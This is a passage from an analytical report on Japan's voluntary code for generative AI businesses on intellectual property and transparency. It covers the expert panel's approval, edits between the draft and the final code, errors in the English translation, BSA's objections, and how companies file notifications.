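Some members of the public who followed the meeting may have been unable to read the draft properly until after the panel had approved it. Fukuda asked them not to take screenshots or make recordings, and said at the end that the documents might not be on the website yet. He expected them to be there by noon, when the meeting should have ended.

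Members spent much of the hour discussing which businesses the code covers and what counts as an explanation. Three also gave their view of the code as a whole. Toshiko Takenaka, the law professor who had worried about physical AI, said she supported the text as it stood.

Yosuke Okada, the head of ABEJA, had objected more strongly than anyone else in December. He now called the result very positive overall and said AI businesses would find it easier to follow than the earlier drafts. The text had also become easier to decline, and ABEJA declined Principles 2 and 3 ten weeks later.

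Koji Okumura supported the code for a different reason. He said that as AI spreads, businesses will have to talk to many groups of people, and neither side really knows what information to ask for or provide. The code could give them a starting point. He withdrew the word "standard" as too strong and preferred to call the code a reference, which he expected the government to improve little by little. His case is modest but fairly convincing, because even a business that declines to follow a principle has to publish reasons that others can answer.

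### What "broadly approved" means

At the end of the meeting, the chair, Toshiya Watanabe, asked the members to approve the direction of the draft and to leave the corrections and later work on a list of questions and answers to him. According to the minutes, the members collectively answered "no objection".

Jiji Press' *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* reported the same day that the panel had "broadly approved" a plan to adopt the code. The phrase is accurate, but the panel did not vote. Its members accepted the direction of a text they knew would still change, and they held no further public meeting before the government adopted it.

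Some members still had reservations when they approved the draft. A few minutes earlier, Yoshiyuki Tamura had said he had not really changed his view that the exemption for low-risk systems was too narrow. Atsushi Okada, the lawyer, still doubted that businesses would answer requests under Principle 2 when they might be sued. Both could let the draft go ahead because the secretariat had promised to keep reviewing it.

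Director-General Nakahara closed the meeting with a rough timetable. He wanted to publish the code before the end of the summer. Autumn was one option for putting it into effect, but he would first consider the circumstances of those affected. He said the government ultimately wanted a virtuous circle in which AI businesses grow and rights holders keep creating. He added that generative AI and the content industry were among the 17 priority fields of Prime Minister Takaichi's government.

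### From the August draft to the final code

The two texts are nearly identical. The table compares the Cabinet Office's Japanese draft of August 18 with its provisional English translation of the final code, leaving out differences of style.

| Passage | August draft | Final code in English | Who had raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Program" in Principles 2 and 3 | Instructions to a computer, combined so as to produce a single result | No definition | Tamura |
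| "Content" in Principle 3 | Defined by reference to a 2004 law on the content industry | No definition | Nobody at the meeting |
| Footnotes to Principles 2 and 3 | No questions about whether the work itself was crawled | No such questions "beyond the scope" of the reference information | Okumura |
| Paragraphs on market reputation and fees | Divided differently in Principles 2 and 3 | Divided the same way in both | Okumura |
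| Policy on answering requests | A business should set one "to avoid an excessive burden" | No mention of an excessive burden | Nobody at the meeting |
| Note on businesses that face legal proceedings | Principle 2 only | Both principles | Okumura, who asked if its absence from Principle 3 was intended |
| Company E, which adapts a general model for one industry | "Is a generative AI business" | Sentence missing | Nobody at the meeting |

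Tamura opened the discussion by questioning the draft's definition of "program". He thought it looked unbalanced to define that word but not computer games or animation, which appear in the same list. He also raised a practical concern that a program posted online might have a bug that stops it from producing a single result, yet its owner might still have a claim about it.

The secretariat replied that it had taken the definition from the 2004 law. It agreed that a voluntary code did not need the precision of a statute and offered to consider deleting the definition. The deletion is sensible but changes little, because the principles still cover only programs that present text, images, sound and similar material by computer.

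Okumura's comments led to two edits. He thought readers would miss that the footnotes rule out questions about a work itself, and suggested contrasting these more clearly with questions about a web address. The new wording makes that contrast by mentioning the reference information.

Okumura's other comment was about layout. The draft divided the same paragraphs differently under Principles 2 and 3, and he warned that readers of such a code look for meaning in small differences. The secretariat admitted that it had not checked carefully enough, and the paragraphs now match.

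### The note on legal proceedings

In the same paragraphs, a note under Principle 2 suggests that a business consider its legal strategy when deciding how to respond to proceedings against it. Okumura noticed that Principle 3 had no such note. He assumed the omission was deliberate, given the pledge that users make under Principle 3, and the secretariat confirmed this.

The English translation of the final code nevertheless contains the note under Principle 3. It also adds "details of legal proceedings" to the things a business should consider when it sets its policy on answering users. The August draft had those words only under Principle 2.

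Most likely, someone copied text from Principle 2 and did not adapt all of it. The whole passage now matches the one in Principle 2 almost word for word, apart from the name for the person asking. Further down, under the English text of Principle 3, it is not enough for businesses to say they have no system for carrying out "Principle 2", where the Japanese draft had "this principle".

The mistake could have been made only in the translation, or it could already have been in the Japanese, since copying the paragraph from Principle 2 would have been the easiest way to fix the layout Okumura had complained about. The Japanese text is the official one, so the note is part of the code only if it appears there. A company reading the English should not treat the note as a change of policy.

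### Problems in the translation

The translator probably also introduced some of the other differences in the table, because the English also shortens passages that nobody had questioned. The draft covers foreign businesses that offer a service to Japan, "including but not limited to" services that Japanese nationals can use. The English omits "but not limited to". In the example of company B, the draft refers to data "about company C", but the English refers only to data that C provides.

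Other errors could affect how a foreign business handles a request:

- **Who names the developer:** In the Japanese draft, a provider that *receives* a question it cannot answer names the developer of its model. The English says this applies if "the requesting party" is a generative AI business.
- **Who proves what:** In the draft, the person asking under Principle 2 gives the business enough reason to believe that they qualify. The English has "the requesting generative AI businesses" provide the grounds.
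- **What is sensitive:** The draft limits sensitive information to trade secrets and matters of safety or security. The English says "including" or "such as", so a company could read the category as wider.
- **Where to look:** The footnote to Principle 2 sends the reader to "typical terms of service examples". The draft refers to the example in the code's own detailed provisions.

Most readers could work out the first two from the context. The third matters more, because a business could use the looser English to withhold information that the Japanese text does not protect. The Cabinet Office disclaims responsibility for the translation. But it wants foreign companies to follow the code, and many of their lawyers will read it in English first.

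### The promised questions and answers

Atsushi Okada had suggested that the secretariat publish its answers to common questions as they came in. At the end of the meeting, Watanabe asked for a list of these answers that would cover the points members had raised. Without such a list, businesses can find the secretariat's answers on scope and explanations only in the minutes.

The list was not among the documents published with the code on August 25, according to the National Diet Library. Watanabe had said that work on the list would follow the corrections and had set no deadline, so its absence did not break a promise. It is unclear whether the secretariat has published it since.

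### The software industry's letter of August 20

The software group BSA, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, wrote to the government two days after the meeting. BSA (2026) thanked the Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters for consulting those affected. In the Japanese letter, BSA welcomed the code's narrower scope, the statement that the code has no legal force and the protection for sensitive information. It also asked for further changes, most of which it had already requested.

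| Request in the letter | Final code |
|---|---|
| Delete Principles 2 and 3 | Both kept |
| State that Article 30-4 allows copying for data analysis, or stop mentioning training in the measure against infringement | No statement, and training still mentioned |
| Let a client's chatbot also serve prospective customers and similar groups | No mention of them |
| Use watermarks and similar technology as far as "reasonably practicable" | As far as possible |
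| Review principles on intellectual property about every five years | At least once a year |
| Do not bring the code into effect hastily | Adopted five days later |

BSA objected to Principles 2 and 3 mainly because they examine inputs to solve a problem with outputs. It argued that training data has no direct connection with the legal test for infringement. That claim is too strong for Japan, where training data can be evidence of reliance.

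The letter also said the two principles would let people bypass existing rules on evidence. A business would have to respond before anyone had confirmed that the person asking had a valid claim, which could weaken its defense and encourage abusive lawsuits. The concern is reasonable, but both principles are optional.

BSA was right that the code does not explain what "necessary grounds" a business must give to show that an answer is technically impossible. The vagueness probably helps BSA's members more than it hurts them, because the secretariat does not review the grounds.

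BSA made a more unusual argument based on California's Assembly Bill 412, which would have required developers of generative AI to disclose, at copyright owners' request, which of the owners' works they had used for training. BSA knew that the secretariat was following the bill and had discussed it with officials at a recent meeting. It reported that the bill would not go forward because the legislature had concluded that nobody had adequately analyzed its effect on the state's economy. BSA said nobody had adequately analyzed the Japanese code's economic effect either, and urged the government to take more time.

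The comparison is fairly weak, because the bill would have created a legal duty. But the letter confirms that BSA had private access to the secretariat while it was working on the text. It also suggests that the secretariat had looked beyond the EU for models of Principle 2.

BSA's concern about Article 30-4 was the wording of one of the nine protective measures, which is for businesses not to infringe intellectual property when they use data, "including" for development and training. BSA feared that readers would conclude that lawful training infringes copyright. A careful reading doesn't support that conclusion, because a business that stays within Article 30-4 does not infringe copyright. Still, a short clarification would not have harmed rights holders.

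The request for a review every five years was harder to justify. A company may replace its models several times in that period, so its published account of how it protects intellectual property could be badly out of date.

None of these requests changed the final text. One likely reason is that the government had only five days. Another is that the panel had left it to Watanabe to correct the wording, and deleting two of the three principles would have gone well beyond that.

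### The adoption

The Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters published the code and the sample disclosures in Japanese and English on Tuesday, August 25. The Japanese text of the code is 14 pages long and the English translation is 16. Neither the National Diet Library's notice nor Akinai's later report mentions a cabinet decision or a meeting of the headquarters, and a voluntary code would not normally need either.

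Some traces of earlier drafts remain. The second part of the code still has the heading "Principles and Exceptions", although the secretariat had deleted the exception for open-source software. The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, the English version of the sample disclosures, still contains a note that the samples are meant to help businesses prepare their public comments, although the comment period had ended seven months earlier. These slips do no real harm, but they suggest that nobody had much time for a final check.

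Kimi Onoda, the minister of state for intellectual property strategy, announced the code at a press conference the same day. Onoda cited the spirit of the AI act as the code's basis, as Akinai reported, and hoped for a virtuous circle in which people could use generative AI safely and would therefore use it more, which would in turn help its development.

Nakahara had also spoken of a virtuous circle a week earlier, but between AI businesses and the owners of creative works. In the remarks Akinai quoted, Onoda emphasized users and developers. That emphasis is close to the reasoning in the 2025 intellectual property plan, which treated disclosure partly as a way to encourage hesitant companies to use AI. Onoda may also have had the AI side of the policy in mind, since the Cabinet Office's summary of a December 2025 meeting lists Onoda as the minister for AI strategy.

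### "Require" and "urge"

Jiji Press wrote in its August 18 headline that Japan would "require" AI firms to disclose their training data, but the article correctly said the panel was "urging" them to do so. A week later, Jiji used "urges" in its headline and explained that the code was not legally binding. Amber V also used "urging" in a September 1 headline.

The word "require" is wrong because the code is voluntary. All three headlines also overstate the disclosure, since Principle 1 concerns only an outline of the data. An illustrator who read only the headlines might expect to be able to search the data for her own pictures.

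The code's wording can make it sound mandatory. In the English translation, businesses "shall disclose" the items in Principle 1 and "must provide" reasons for any gaps. Readers need the general part to learn that these phrases apply only to businesses that have chosen to accept the code.

### Notifications from October 26

The secretariat began accepting notifications on October 26, two months after the adoption. This was within the autumn period Nakahara had mentioned and gave businesses some time to prepare.

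A business fills in a short form with its name, its representative, a contact person and the address of the web page where it has published its disclosures, then emails the form to the secretariat. If a business cannot easily publish its disclosures on its own site, it can send them in and the Cabinet Office will post them on its own website. This should help very small developers, who might otherwise have to build a web page.

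According to the notes on the Cabinet Office's form, the secretariat confirms that a business is operating and that the page contains the information about accepting the code before it adds the business to the list. These checks should keep out fictitious companies and dead links.

The form has no field for the principles a business follows or the models it covers, so the secretariat would have to read every page to count how many businesses answer questions under Principle 2. The government may want that count when it reviews the code. On October 23, Digital Minister Furukawa told reporters that the government would follow up on the notifications and update the code as needed.

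Akinai reported that the Digital Agency is also considering whether to include material from the code in its revised guidelines on government use of generative AI. If it does, the code could matter to companies that sell AI to the state, as Yosuke Okada had feared.

The five businesses that filed on the first day were still the only ones on the list when the secretariat updated it on October 27. The secretariat warned that a notification could take time to appear, so others may have filed by then.
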